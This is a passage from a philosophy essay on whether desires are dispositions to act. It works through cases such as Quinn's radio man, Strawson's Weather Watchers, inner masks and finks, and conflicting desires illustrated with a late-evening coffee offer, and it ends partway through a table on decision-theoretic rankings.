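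The experiments and Schwitzgebel's arguments are therefore largely compatible. People may sort cards and draw inferences using structured representations even if no single representation corresponds to "Cynthia believes that there is beer in the fridge". Representations may also explain what believers do without belonging to the nature of belief, contrary to what Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think. Molecules, for example, explain why glasses and parchments break, but fragility is not a particular arrangement of molecules.

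### Explaining the past and predicting the future

The original worry remains stronger for some kinds of dispositionalism than for others. A behaviourist who defines wanting to tour as a readiness to make certain movements can say only that the purchase fits a pattern. Lewis's reductive account does better because it lets us distinguish a desire that caused the purchase from one that did not, provided people really have separate inner states that match their desires.

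A liberal dispositionalist can appeal to thoughts and feelings to decide which desire someone acted on. If Schroeder pictured country lanes as he paid for the bicycle and never thought of his neighbours, his desire to tour was manifesting itself at the time and his vanity was not. This is some reason to say that he bought it for touring. But people often act without any such thoughts, and vanity can influence them without their noticing. In those cases the liberal dispositionalist must either learn something about the underlying process or accept that there may be no answer.

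Which desire caused an action matters less for predicting what someone will do next. If Schroeder's doctor forbids long rides, his vanity may keep him cycling, even if it had nothing to do with the purchase. Anyone who wants to predict his behavior in new circumstances should find out about both desires, and asking what he would do in various situations is a good way to do that.

However, a pattern that has held so far may not hold in circumstances nobody has observed. Someone who knew only that glass breaks when struck would be surprised to see a glassblower bend it, while someone who understood its structure could predict that it softens when hot. Mechanisms can also explain how dispositions change over time. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe the "sleeper effect", in which a person rejects a claim because she distrusts the newspaper that printed it, but gradually comes to believe it as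 she stops associating it with the newspaper. Her words and actions on the day she reads it may give no sign that she will later believe it.

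## Is a desire a disposition to act?

So far, we have treated Ines's desire for a beer as her readiness to get one in whatever way she can. Many philosophers think that wanting something is nothing more than this kind of readiness. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, call this view the main dogma about desire, because writers since Hume have usually assumed it without defending it in detail. If the view is true, Ines's pleasure at the thought of a cold beer, and the way her mind keeps returning to it, merely tend to accompany her desire. The view is false if someone can be ready to bring something about without wanting it, or can want it without being ready to act.

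### Direction of fit

Anscombe described a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. At the end the two lists should match. If the shopper's list says butter and he has picked up margarine, he should change what is in the basket. If the detective has written "butter" when the basket holds margarine, the detective should change his list. Philosophers say that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit, because beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopper's.

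This is hard to explain without the lists. On one reading, beliefs ought to fit the world and the world ought to fit desires, although it is odd to say that the world ought to provide Ines with a beer because she wants one. On another, the world tends to cause true beliefs, while desires tend to cause changes in the world that satisfy them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is little sign of a consensus.

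Michael Smith, in a 1987 paper and in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994), explained the difference between belief and desire in terms of dispositions. When it appears to someone that p is false, a belief that p tends to disappear, while a desire that p tends to persist and to dispose her to make p true. When Ines opens the fridge and finds it empty, she stops believing that there is beer in it, but she still wants a beer and puts on her coat to go and buy one.

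These are only tendencies. A football fan may stop caring whether his team wins once it is four goals down, and a proud father may go on believing in his son's talent after every failed audition. A reductionist will also object that Smith's account doesn't define desire or belief without mental terms, since "It appears to her that p is false" describes a mental state with the same direction of fit as a belief. The account still helps to tell desires from beliefs.

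The account fits well with the refined definition of desire as a disposition to do whatever one believes is likely to bring about what one desires.

### A stutter and a double fault

Because of the word "whatever", this definition doesn't imply that the woman who stutters wants to stutter. She is disposed to stutter, but she isn't disposed to do whatever she believes would make her stutter. If she thinks that telephone calls bring it on, she avoids them, and if she heard of a drug that made it worse, she wouldn't take it. By contrast, what Ines does to get a beer changes with her beliefs about where the beer is.

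Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player is harder because it involves a belief about means. The player believes that if he serves in a certain way he will double fault, and the thought makes him so nervous that he serves in just that way. He is disposed to do something he believes will produce a double fault, though he doesn't want one. But his disposition is narrow. He also believes he would double fault if he hit both balls straight into the ground, and he has no tendency to do that.

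Ruth Millikan and David Papineau instead hold that a desire is a state whose function is to produce actions that satisfy it, much as a heart's function is to pump blood. The player's belief may make him double fault, but that is not its function, so the belief is not a desire, even if he is so jittery that every thought of a double fault produces one. However, a desire may fail to dispose a person to act, just as a diseased heart may be unable to pump, so this account is not strictly dispositional.

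A sense of duty causes more trouble for the refined definition. Suppose Carla thinks she ought to go to a dull parents' meeting, and does whatever she believes will get her there, such as booking a babysitter and looking up the bus. On this definition, she wants to go. John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon think that judging something good or obligatory can move a person to act without any prior desire. If so, the definition treats two different states as one. Smith's supporters can reply that such a judgement moves Carla only if she already wants something, perhaps to be a good parent. They can also concede that she wants to go only in a thin sense, and that wanting in the full sense includes looking forward to it. The second reply seems closer to how people talk, since Carla may well say she is going but doesn't want to. But it gives up the idea that a disposition to act is enough for wanting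 in the full sense.

### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that disposes him to turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. He doesn't do this to hear anything or to achieve any further end. Unlike the stutterer, he would presumably adapt to circumstances, for example by looking for a socket if a radio is unplugged.

Quinn thought this state would give the man no reason to turn on radios, even from his own point of view, because he sees nothing good in doing so. Many philosophers have concluded that the man does not really desire to turn them on, and that desiring something always involves evaluating it as good.

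Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker disagree in their chapter of *The Nature of Desire*. If we add the missing evaluation, so that the man believes that turning on radios is good in itself, his behaviour is no easier to understand, and he now has a strange belief as well. Döring and Eker distinguish whether he is pursuing a goal from whether the goal is sensible, since people can pursue absurd goals.

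Whether the man in Quinn's example is pursuing a goal depends on details that Quinn left out. The man may feel a compulsion that keeps interrupting what he wants to do. Döring and Eker suggest that a desire, unlike a compulsion, disposes people to form long-term intentions, to fit these into their other plans and to adopt general policies. Someone with a compulsion plans around it, as he would plan around a bad knee. A man who wanted radios to be on might leave home early to pass the electrical shop, and would be sorry to hear of a power cut. Quinn mentions only radios that the man sees. If the man would never go looking for one, that is some reason to deny that he wants radios to be on.

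Lauria and Deonna are not fully persuaded. They point out that a woman who thinks it good to turn on radios would seem irrational, however odd her opinion, if she walked past one without turning it on, so an evaluation may justify an action without making it less bizarre. They also doubt that a policy of turning on radios would be any less puzzling. Requiring desires to involve planning may also be too demanding. Döring and Eker object to defining desire as a belief about goodness because a dog can want to play ball without having such a belief, but dogs don't adopt policies either. It would be safer to say that a desire typically affects whatever planning a creature can do.

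The radio man raises a different problem from the stutterer, because he is sensitive to means but his disposition seems unconnected to the rest of his mind. A dispositionalist can say that a desire must be connected to more of a person's mind than this without saying that the person must think well of what he wants.

### Wanting what no action could bring about

Galen Strawson describes the Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures rooted to the ground who care about the weather but can never act. They cannot even decide to imagine something, and they know they cannot change the weather. Strawson concludes that a creature can have desires without being disposed to act in any way.

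One reply is that the Weather Watchers do have such dispositions, but that their constitution permanently masks them. Döring and Eker describe Wendy, a Weather Watcher who longs for snow and dislikes rain, and compare two claims:

1. If Wendy could imagine things at will, and thought that imagining snow would help to bring snow, she would imagine snow.
2. If Wendy could imagine things at will, and thought that imagining rain would help to bring rain, she would imagine rain.

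The first claim seems true and the second false. But it is impossible for Wendy to imagine anything at will, and on the standard theory of conditionals, from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, any conditional with an impossible "if" clause is trivially true, so both claims would be true. Döring and Eker reject this part of the theory because the difference between the two claims seems to reflect a real fact about Wendy's mind. Ashwell (2014) suggests more generally that recent work on dispositions may undermine some assumptions behind the objections to action-based theories.

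The two claims show that Wendy has different attitudes to snow and rain. But we accept the first only because we already know how she feels about snow. If she felt nothing about the weather, it would be hard to see what could make either claim true. Her feelings therefore seem more basic to her desire than actions she could not possibly perform.

Döring and Eker think that Wendy merely wishes for snow and does not desire it, because nobody can desire something while believing that nothing she could do would help to bring it about. They say the same about an example from Timothy Schroeder (not the Schroeder of the bicycle example), in which an ancient Greek mathematician longs for pi to be an irrational number but knows that he has no influence over it. Timothy Schroeder also imagines someone who wants a committee to decide in his favour without his intervention. Acting to bring this about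 seems self-defeating, but Döring and Eker reply that he could do plenty, such as asking a well-connected uncle not to make any telephone calls.

The distinction between desires and wishes matches some ordinary talk, but it implies that a change in one belief can turn a desire into a mere wish. A woman whose husband is missing at sea wants him back. When his body is found, she learns that nothing can bring him back, but her longing may be as strong as ever. It would be strange to say that she no longer wants what she wanted the day before.

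Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, calls such desires helpless. His main examples are whimsical desires, such as wanting the sun to shine on some date in the remote future, rather than grief, because grieving people are often disposed to act, even if what they do is futile. Whimsical desires concern things that have no value in themselves for the person and play no part in her idea of a good life. To answer the objection that these are just idle thoughts, Milligan describes Mr X, who has written a paper arguing that Torter, a strange substance on a distant planet, is H₂O. His best friend, Mr Y, has no interest in Torter but wants X to be right, so once he understands the paper, he wants Torter to be H₂O. Y's desire has a "borrowed seriousness" because he cares about his friend. But he can do nothing to make it true, and he isn't frustrated enough to do anything else.

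The obvious reply is that Y would act if he thought he could turn Torter into H₂O. Milligan objects that the stimulus for a disposition to act cannot include a change in what the agent thinks desirable, or in what he thinks would bring it about. Gandhi would perhaps have killed people if he had come to think murder desirable, but he had no murderous disposition. Milligan concludes that Y is, at most, disposed to acquire a disposition to act.

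The Gandhi example supports only the first of these restrictions. Someone who comes to think murder desirable has changed what he wants, but Ines wants the same thing before and after she finds out that the corner shop sells beer. If new beliefs about means could not trigger a disposition, the refined definition would lose the feature that distinguishes Ines from the stutterer. So Y may well have a disposition to act, but we learn very little about his desire from it. We learn more from the fact that he would be delighted if astronomers confirmed the theory.

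Desires about the past raise the same issue. A student holding her exam results in a sealed envelope wants to have passed, although she knows she can no longer affect her mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions David Wall's reply that people are disposed to act even on desires like this but are unlikely to do so if they are moderately reasonable. That may be true of the student, but her racing heart and her daydreams about a good result are surely better signs of what she wants than anything she would do if she believed she could change the past.

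### Must a desire have shown itself?

Alvarez counts thoughts and feelings like the student's as manifestations of desire. On her view, people manifest desires by pursuing what they want, by expressing themselves, as when a hungry baby cries, and through bodily changes such as salivating. They can also manifest desires inwardly, in daydreams, deliberation and emotions. A woman who hides her envy of a friend's success may realise from it that she wants professional recognition herself.

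This makes it easy to allow that the Weather Watchers and Mr Y have desires. But Alvarez also thinks that nobody can have a desire that she has never manifested in any way. In this respect, having a desire is unlike being fragile and more like being a smoker. Someone can be a smoker while she is asleep, but only if she has smoked before.

A critic might say that paralysis or coercion could mask a desire from the moment someone acquires it. Alvarez replies that a paralysed person can still manifest her desires in thought and feeling. Only complete unconsciousness would block every manifestation. A woman in a coma may keep the desires she had before, but Alvarez finds it implausible that she could acquire new ones. If she expresses a new desire on waking, we have no grounds for saying she had it during the coma.

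This last step is not decisive, because a lack of grounds for attributing a desire to someone doesn't show that they lacked it. People also seem to have many desires that have never crossed their minds. Ines presumably wants her bath not to be full of eels. She has never thought about this, but she would be horrified to find them there. Alvarez could say this desire is part of a more general desire for comfort, which Ines has often manifested.

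The requirement also makes desires depend on a person's history. Suppose an exact duplicate of Ines came into existence a moment ago, asleep. If dispositions depend only on intrinsic properties, as Lewis thought, the duplicate is disposed to do, think and feel everything that Ines is. On Alvarez's view, it has no desires yet, because it has not manifested any. It seems better to treat past manifestations as evidence of a desire, usually the best evidence, than as something a desire requires.

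### Pleasure, goodness, attention and learning

Other theories define desire by things the action-based theory treats as accompaniments. On the simplest pleasure-based theory, to desire that p is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that p and displeasure in its seeming that not-p. Strawson favours a theory of this kind, on which the Weather Watchers can want sunshine. It also explains why Carla can say she doesn't want to go to the meeting. But many philosophers think people feel pleasure because they get what they want. If wanting snow is just being disposed to enjoy it, "she was pleased because she wanted snow" explains little more than the medical student's remark about opium.

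Another tradition, which may go back to Socrates, connects desire with goodness. In its simplest version, to desire something is to believe it is good. Döring and Eker offer counterexamples in both directions. The incurable optimist Pollyanna, unjustly sentenced to six years in prison, may believe her sentence is good because she will have time to read, but she doesn't want to go to prison. And someone in a business meeting may want to tell an offensive joke although she sees nothing good in telling it.

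Lewis also argued that this theory conflicts with standard decision theory. Let A be the proposition that Carla goes to the meeting, and G the proposition that her going would be good. If desires are beliefs about goodness, the strength of her desire for A should equal the probability she gives to G, on a suitable scale. In decision theory, how desirable A is depends only on what she expects to be the case if A is true, so learning A does not change it. Learning A should therefore not change the probability of G either:

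*P(G) = P(G | A)*

Suppose Carla considers A and G independent and gives each a probability of 1/2, so the equation holds. She then learns that at least one of them is true. This rules out one of four equally likely combinations. P(G) rises to 2/3, while P(G | A) stays at 1/2, so the equation no longer holds. Several philosophers have replied by formulating the theory differently.

Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid Lewis's argument by saying that to desire something is for it to appear good, not to believe that it is good. A stick in water can look bent to someone who knows it is straight, and telling the joke can seem good to someone who knows it isn't. But nothing appears good to a person in dreamless sleep, who still has standing desires. A defender could say that the sleeper's desires are dispositions for things to appear good to her, but this would be another dispositional theory, with an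 experience instead of an action as the manifestation.

Scanlon describes desire in terms of attention. On his view, someone desires a new computer if the thought of it keeps occurring to her in a favourable light, so that she notices apparent reasons to buy one. This can continue even after she has decided that she has no good reason to buy one. Scanlon offers this only as a sufficient condition, and desires affect attention in other ways too. A woman who wants Ohio State to win a football game will notice any news about the game, whether or not it gives her a reason to want them to win.

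Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) uses neuroscience to argue that action, pleasure and some kinds of attention have a common cause in the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine. This system compares the rewards an animal expects with those it gets, and the result changes how the animal will respond in future. On Schroeder's view, to desire that p is to use representations of p to drive this kind of learning. Carolyn Morillo had identified the activity of the same system with pleasure. Schroeder replies that this activity causes pleasure but is not identical to it, and there is evidence that rats still enjoy tastes after losing their reward systems.

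On Schroeder's theory, a creature could want sunny days even if it couldn't move and felt nothing about the weather, as long as it learned in the right way. This sounds wrong to most people. Schroeder can reply that science sometimes shows that a familiar thing lacks features people thought essential. But his theory then describes the mechanism behind human desires, and someone asking whether Rudolfo the alien wants to become a tax lawyer may not care whether Rudolfo has that mechanism.

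The theories give different answers about the three main cases:

| Theory | Does the stutterer want to stutter? | Does the radio man want radios on? | Do the Weather Watchers want sunshine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any disposition to act | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disposition to take believed means | No | Yes, if he adapts his means | Only if a disposition can be impossible to manifest |
| Disposition to pleasure | No, if she dislikes it | No, if he is indifferent | Yes |
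| Appearance of goodness | No | No | Yes, if it seems good to them |
| Directed attention | No | No, if he sees no reason for it | Yes, if they dwell on its merits |
| Reward-based learning | Only if stuttering acts as a reward | Only if radios being on acts as a reward | Yes, if they learn in this way |

### Desire as a whole pattern

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, treats a desire as a whole set of dispositions rather than any one of these features. For him, wanting his daughter to do well at school means being disposed to encourage her, to leave her in peace with her homework, to be pleased by her successes, and to be anxious if she seems not to be working. It also means being disposed to make plans for her education and to reject incompatible desires, such as a wish that she would drop out to pursue a career in fashion. As with belief, a person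 has the desire if their dispositions fit the pattern well enough. The reward system matters only because, in humans, it helps to produce the pattern.

A desire can keep the same strength while its effects vary. A mother may be less ready to help her child when she is sleepy or in a low mood, but she surely doesn't want the child's welfare less every evening. If a desire were only a disposition to act, it would be hard to deny that she does. A broader account helps to explain such cases because it treats a desire as a pattern, one part of which can weaken for a while as the rest stays the same.

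The stutterer has almost none of the dispositions that make up wanting to stutter. The radio man has some of the behaviour and little else, so the best answer may be that he "kind of" wants to turn on radios. Carla acts and plans like someone who wants to go to the meeting but doesn't feel the way such a person would. The Weather Watchers count as wanting sunshine because they have an excuse for doing nothing about it.

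*A puzzle about desire*, a paper in *Synthese*, raises an objection to any theory on which all desires are dispositions. People seem to know some of their desires in an especially direct and secure way, but they don't seem to know any of their dispositions that way. The paper therefore defends the view that some desires are conscious experiences. A craving for beer, for example, does seem to be something one simply feels.

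Schwitzgebel thinks that even a brief desire for a beer is a set of dispositions, which vanish when he gets the beer. The craving is a sign or manifestation of them. If he felt the craving but wasn't inclined to go to the fridge, and wouldn't be disappointed to find no beer there, he would have only a "wraith" of a desire. He can add that cravings are excellent evidence of desires because the dispositions usually come with them. On this view, people can be mistaken about what they want, as they sometimes seem to be. For example, a man may feel a craving, open the fridge, and realise when he sees the beer that he doesn't want one.

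The stutterer and the tennis player don't support this wider account over the refined action-based one, because sensitivity to means is enough to handle both cases. The cases that only a purely behavioural account gets wrong involve people who think and feel as if they wanted something but have no relevant way to act, such as the Weather Watchers, Mr Y and the student with the envelope.

The disadvantage of the wider account is that attributing a desire takes more evidence. Suppose a badger digs under a fence to reach some peanuts, then climbs over it after the gardener has buried wire along the bottom. On an action-based account, this is good evidence that the badger wants the peanuts. On Schwitzgebel's account, we also need some reason to think that an empty bowl would disappoint it. We can ask other people how they feel, and we know that they are broadly like us, but with a badger we have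 to rely on its similarities to us in brain and behaviour. An observer who knows only how the badger gets past fences can say that its goal is to reach the peanuts, and leave open whether it wants them.

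## How can one agent be disposed in opposite directions?

At ten in the evening a friend offers Marta a cup of coffee. She loves the taste and wants one, but she also wants to sleep, so she says no. Ashwell (2009), in *Desires and dispositions*, uses a case like this to show that people often have conflicting desires at the same time. Richardson describes such conflicts more generally as cases in which someone desires that p, desires that q, and recognises that p and q cannot both come true.

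The case is awkward for the view that to want coffee is to be disposed to get some. The cup is within reach, and only another desire keeps Marta from drinking it. If she is disposed to refuse the coffee, it is hard to see how she can also be disposed to drink it.

Marta may well say "No thanks, I don't want any," but that doesn't show that she lacks the desire, since people say this even about desires they have. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* gives the example of someone who denies wanting to go to the pub and means only that other things heavily outweigh the desire. Marta would surely admit, if pressed, that she would love a cup.

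### One disposition or two?

Functionalists usually assume that a person's attitudes determine what she is disposed to do only in combination, as with Bob and his umbrella. All of Marta's beliefs and desires together dispose her to refuse the coffee. On this holistic picture, she has only one disposition for each situation, so her dispositions do not conflict even though her desires do.

The simple conditional analysis gives the same result. Compare two claims:

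1. If someone offered Marta coffee now, she would drink it.
2. If someone offered Marta coffee now, she would refuse it.

Since someone could offer Marta coffee, these claims cannot both be true. If being disposed to do something is just a matter of what one would do, she is disposed only to refuse.

A holist can still say that Marta desires coffee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that a glass in thick packing is no longer disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without the packing. Similarly, Marta is disposed to drink coffee when someone offers it and her sleep is not at risk. On this view, her desire consists in what she would do in other circumstances, and doesn't dispose her to drink the coffee in front of her.

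Ashwell argues that conflicting desires involve conflicting behavioural dispositions. On this view, Marta is disposed to drink this cup of coffee and also disposed to leave it. Ashwell thinks philosophers have overlooked this possibility because they concentrate on beliefs, and a person's beliefs are usually coherent. Her view fits the experience of being torn, in which both desires seem present at once. But it requires one of Marta's dispositions to mask the other, that is, to stop it from manifesting. The usual examples of masks are outside the thing that has the disposition, like the packing that keeps a fragile glass from breaking.

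### Can a thing mask its own disposition?

*Having a Disposition and Making a Contribution* (Johansen, 2025) discusses Ashwell's example of a disposition masked by part of the object itself. A poisonous berry has an indigestible skin, so anyone who swallows it whole comes to no harm. Peeling the berry would not make it poisonous, because it already is.

In *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010), Ashwell argued that anyone who accepts finks and masks should accept that they can be intrinsic to the object. She also argued that philosophers who reject inner masks cannot easily hold that standard dispositions, such as fragility, are intrinsic. Suppose a fruit, like one she discusses, has sour juice but also contains a protein that makes sour things taste sweet. A spray on the tongue stops the protein from working, so people who have used the spray find the fruit sour. The spray changes nothing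 in the fruit, so if the fruit is disposed to taste sour to these people, it must have had that disposition before anyone used the spray. Otherwise the disposition would depend on the fruit's surroundings, and so would not be intrinsic.

A critic can reply that the fruit is never disposed to taste sour, and that the spray merely makes it taste sour, just as the man who hates styrofoam makes a sturdy dish break. This reply seems strained, because the sour taste comes from the fruit's own juice.

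Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, deny that there are inner masks. They imagine that Lewis's sorcerer, instead of standing guard over the glass, enchants it so that it will lose its delicate structure as soon as anything strikes it. They think this glass is not fragile. Their example of a mask concerns lactose intolerance. Joon cannot digest lactose, the sugar in milk, so he adds the enzyme lactase to his milky drinks, but he is still lactose intolerant. Jim's body produces lactase naturally, and it would be odd to say that Jim is also lactose intolerant but carries his own antidote.

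Handfield and Bird also insist on specifying which object has the disposition. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to melt down, but a reactor made up of that pile, its moderating rods and a reliable mechanism for lowering them is not. By the same reasoning, Marta might be disposed to drink coffee if her taste for it were all there was to her, but Marta as a whole is not.

Choi argues that inner masks would commit us to absurd dispositions, and Kittle (2015) explains two of his examples in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*. Aluminium has the kind of microstructure that disposes metals to rust, but a film of oxide forms and protects it. A healthy bird is heavy enough to fall, but it can fly. Choi says that if inner masks are possible, we must accept that aluminium has a masked disposition to rust and that a healthy bird has a masked disposition to drop to the ground in mid-flight.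 Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, adapts another of Choi's ideas, that immunity to inner finks distinguishes dispositions from categorical properties. If these philosophers gave up the ban on inner finks, they would also lose this way of drawing the distinction.

Randolph Clarke defends the idea of inner masks with an example from a childhood game of American football. He broke free of the defenders, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. Clarke thinks that he was able to take the ball all the way, but that he also had a disposition to drop it when running, which masked his disposition to score.

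Tugby (2016), in *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, offers a way to separate cases like Clarke's from cases like Choi's. He imagines a robot, Batfink, with enough charge to kill anyone who touches it and an internal device that disconnects its battery at the moment of contact. Ashwell had already pointed out that such a safeguard seems redundant if the robot has no dangerous disposition. A critic can answer that the robot would acquire the disposition if someone removed the device. Tugby replies that removing the device gives the robot only the lack of a device, and a mere lack cannot be what disposes it to electrocute people, so it must have had the disposition all along.

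Tugby concludes that a thing has an internally finkable disposition if it meets two conditions:

1. It has a part that we would ordinarily think confers the disposition.
2. Someone could physically remove the alleged fink without otherwise adding anything to the thing or altering what it is made of.

Aluminium fails the second condition, because a substance that formed no protective film would not be aluminium. Tugby accepts that the bird is disposed to fall, because it has to work constantly to stay in the air.

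Marta is more like the bird. If she heard that her early meeting was off, and no longer minded when she fell asleep, she would take the coffee without first needing to acquire a new liking for it. Refusing may also take her some effort. The comparison is loose, however, because Tugby's test concerns physically removable parts, and a desire may not be a part of that kind. Handfield and Bird make the related point that answering a sum is something a whole person does, not a component of her brain. The same is true of drinking coffee, so on Ashwell's view the dispositions to drink and to refuse must both belong to Marta herself, not to different parts of her.

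Michael Fara has suggested a compromise, which Handfield and Bird discuss. A man who gets stomach aches from lemons may drink milk before eating one. Fara says the man is still disposed to get a stomach ache, although the milk will prevent one for a while. He would lose the disposition if an operation permanently improved his digestion. This allows for Marta's case, because her concern about sleep will be gone by morning. But a man who gave up alcohol forty years ago may still want a drink every Friday, even though his resolve never weakens. If he does, either permanent inner masks are possible or his desire is partly something other than a disposition to drink.

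### How often must a disposition show itself?

Much of the apparent contradiction in having opposite dispositions comes from leaving out the circumstances. Kittle gives the example of a metallurgist who finds that a metal rod breaks when she drops it in a laboratory kept at 10 to 20 kelvin. The same rod would survive a fall in her kitchen. Wherever the rod is, it is disposed to break when dropped in extreme cold and not disposed to break when dropped at household temperatures. Kittle says that a bird is likewise disposed to fall in a vacuum, however well it flies in ordinary air.

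This is close to what a holist says about Marta in the evening and in the morning. Kittle adds that two opposite dispositions can coexist even in the same circumstances, provided that neither has to manifest every time. A boy might count as disposed to score if he would succeed in 30 per cent of his runs, and as disposed to drop the ball if he would drop it in 20 per cent. He could not have both dispositions if each required 90 per cent. Handfield and Bird agree that opposite dispositions are much less implausible if they are only probabilistic. So if Marta gave in on three evenings out of ten, we could say she was disposed both ways, but she may still want the coffee even if she refuses it every time.

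Johansen's account deals with this by considering one property at a time. Roughly, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it has some intrinsic property such that, across the possible cases in which something has that property and is in the relevant circumstances, the response follows often enough. Everything else about the thing may vary. The following figures are invented, and each is out of 100 possible people who are offered coffee late in the evening:

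| What they have in common with Marta | Drink it | Refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Her liking for coffee | 70 | 30 |
| Her wish to sleep | 20 | 80 |
| Both | 2 | 98 |

If 70 times in 100 is often enough to count as a disposition, Marta is disposed to drink the coffee because she likes it, and disposed to refuse it because she wants to sleep. The last row shows what happens when one person has both properties. The two dispositions don't contradict each other, because each depends on a different property. Johansen's own example is John, who tends to ramble when he is nervous. He has resolved to stop, and with sustained effort he now rambles less than most people, but he would start again if his resolve faltered.

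Johansen's account faces a problem in an example from Choi, where scientists discover that every grain of rice contains a lethal compound and an antidote to it. The account implies that rice would then be poisonous. Johansen answers that in everyday life we usually care about what Ashwell calls superficial dispositions, those that nothing inside the thing would keep from manifesting in ordinary conditions. (The term is unrelated to Schwitzgebel's superficialism.) A cook, for example, needs to know only that the rice is safe to eat.

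Hidden dispositions matter more with people. The antidote is always in the rice, but Marta has reasons to refuse coffee only at some times. A friend who knew only that she refuses it at ten in the evening would not know to bring her a cup on Saturday morning.

### Two people who say no

Leo is at the same table, and he refuses the coffee too. Suppose Marta's desire for coffee has a strength of 3 and her desire for sleep a strength of 5, while Leo has no desire for coffee and a desire for sleep with a strength of 2. Suppose also that strengths add up, with a minus sign for anything that counts against drinking the coffee. Marta's total for drinking it is then 3 − 5 = −2, and Leo's is 0 − 2 = −2.

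An observer who sees only this evening's refusals cannot tell Marta and Leo apart. Nor would it help to find out how much it takes to change their minds. If their host would be hurt by a refusal, and sparing his feelings is worth 3 to each of them, both totals rise to 1 and both drink. Other changes do separate them:

| Circumstances | Marta | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee in the evening | 3 − 5 = −2, refuses | 0 − 2 = −2, refuses |
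| Coffee in the evening from an easily hurt host | 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, drinks | 0 + 3 − 2 = 1, drinks |
| Coffee at breakfast | 3, drinks | 0, indifferent |
| Equally tasty decaffeinated coffee in the evening | 3, drinks | 0, indifferent |
| A late film that each wants to see with a strength of 3 | 3 − 5 = −2, goes to bed | 3 − 2 = 1, stays up |

Coffee at breakfast and decaffeinated coffee offer the taste without threatening sleep, so the choices made there show that Marta wants coffee and Leo doesn't. The film threatens sleep without offering coffee, so the choices about it show that Marta cares more about sleep than Leo does. In general, we can learn about one of two conflicting desires by changing something that matters only to the other. Real desires don't come with numbers, and their strengths may not simply add up, but the method doesn't require them to.

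A holist can accept every line of this table, since each describes what Marta or Leo would do as a whole. So we can't use the table to decide between holism and Ashwell's view. The two views differ over the first line. The holist says Marta and Leo have the same disposition towards the evening coffee for different reasons, while Ashwell says Marta also has a disposition to drink it, which Leo lacks.

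This may show at the table. Marta hesitates before she answers, looks at the pot again, and feels a little regret when the friend takes it away. Leo says no without thinking about it. If wanting coffee is only a disposition to do what one believes will get one some, none of this manifests Marta's desire, because hesitating and feeling regret are not ways of getting coffee. They are at most side effects that an observer can use as evidence. On Schwitzgebel's wider account, regret and the feeling of being torn are among the ways the desire manifests. Marta's wish to sleep then masks only part of the pattern, and she can still feel the rest, which others can sometimes see.

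Defenders of the wider account can therefore rely less on inner masks. They can say that Marta wants the coffee because she has most of the relevant dispositions and an excuse for not drinking it. Someone who defines desire purely by action can point only to her disposition to drink it, which does not manifest this evening, and must either accept inner masks or return to what she would do at breakfast.

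Signs of conflict can mislead, however. Marta might hesitate because she is wondering whether the coffee is decaffeinated. A person can also have conflicting desires without being undecided. Someone recovering from an addiction may badly want the drug but have no doubt that she should refuse it, whereas someone with conflicting desires about a cream cake may still be deciding whether to eat it.

### Why belief is different

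Schwitzgebel thinks that nobody can have the full pattern of dispositions for both a belief and its contrary, any more than someone can be thoroughly extraverted and thoroughly introverted. So he calls people like Juliet in-between. Representationalists think someone can have both beliefs, because a mind could store two contradictory representations. Eric Mandelbaum holds that anyone who hears that dogs are made of paper comes to believe it while still believing that they are not, because the mind stores the claim, which then influences thought. Schwitzgebel replies that we would still have to explain in which respects someone with both beliefs acts and reacts like a believer in each, and that once we have done so, saying she has two beliefs adds no information.

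The same argument does not apply to desire, because beliefs and desires differ in what counts as an exception. Wanting to drink a cup of coffee involves drinking it when one can, and wanting not to drink it involves leaving it alone. Nobody can do both, but Marta can have both desires, because her wish to sleep excuses her for not drinking the coffee, just as stinginess excused Joe for denying that he had any beer. A contrary belief is not an excuse of this kind. If she doesn't look for coffee in the cupboard because she believes there is none, we say that she doesn't believe there is some, not that she believes it but has an excuse for not looking.

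Direction of fit explains the difference. Evidence that there is no coffee tends to end the belief that there is some, but learning that coffee would keep her awake need not end Marta's desire for it. Degrees of belief and strengths of desire differ in a similar way. If a person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, then

*P(p) + P(not-p) = 1*

so she cannot become more confident that there is coffee in the cupboard without becoming less confident that there is none. No such law connects the 3 and the 5. Marta could come to love coffee twice as much and care about sleep as much as ever.

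People also seem to find out about beliefs and desires differently. On one account of self-knowledge, Marta can tell whether she believes there is coffee in the cupboard by thinking about the cupboard, without looking into her own mind. Some philosophers have extended this account to desire, so that she would find out whether she wants coffee by thinking only about coffee. Ashwell disagrees, and thinks Marta must attend both to the coffee and to her own feelings. The question about the cupboard has one correct answer, but when Marta attends to her feelings, she may well find that they are mixed.

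Some philosophers think that no rational person really wants both a thing and its opposite. They would say that Marta wants the taste of the coffee and a good night's sleep, which are not opposites. *On essentially conflicting desires* (2009) argues that desires are inconsistent if the person could not fulfil them all, whatever their logical form, and that such conflicts are quite common. Redescribing Marta's desires doesn't help a dispositionalist much either, since she must still either drink the coffee or leave it.

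Schwitzgebel counts a readiness to reject incompatible desires among the dispositions that make up a desire. Marta doesn't reject her wish to sleep, so in the evening she might seem to fit less closely the pattern for wanting coffee than she does in the morning, though she need not want it any less. He can avoid this result by again treating the conflict as an excuse, but then a desire can involve very little readiness to reject incompatible ones.

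### What a single ranking leaves out

Decision theorists usually represent what an agent wants as a single ranking of outcomes, often with numbers called utilities. Critics sometimes complain that a ranking hides conflict. If it covers only this evening's two options, it does, because Marta and Leo both rank refusing above drinking. A ranking of fuller outcomes keeps more. Using the same strengths as before, the utilities are:

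| Outcome | Marta | Leo |
|---|---|---|
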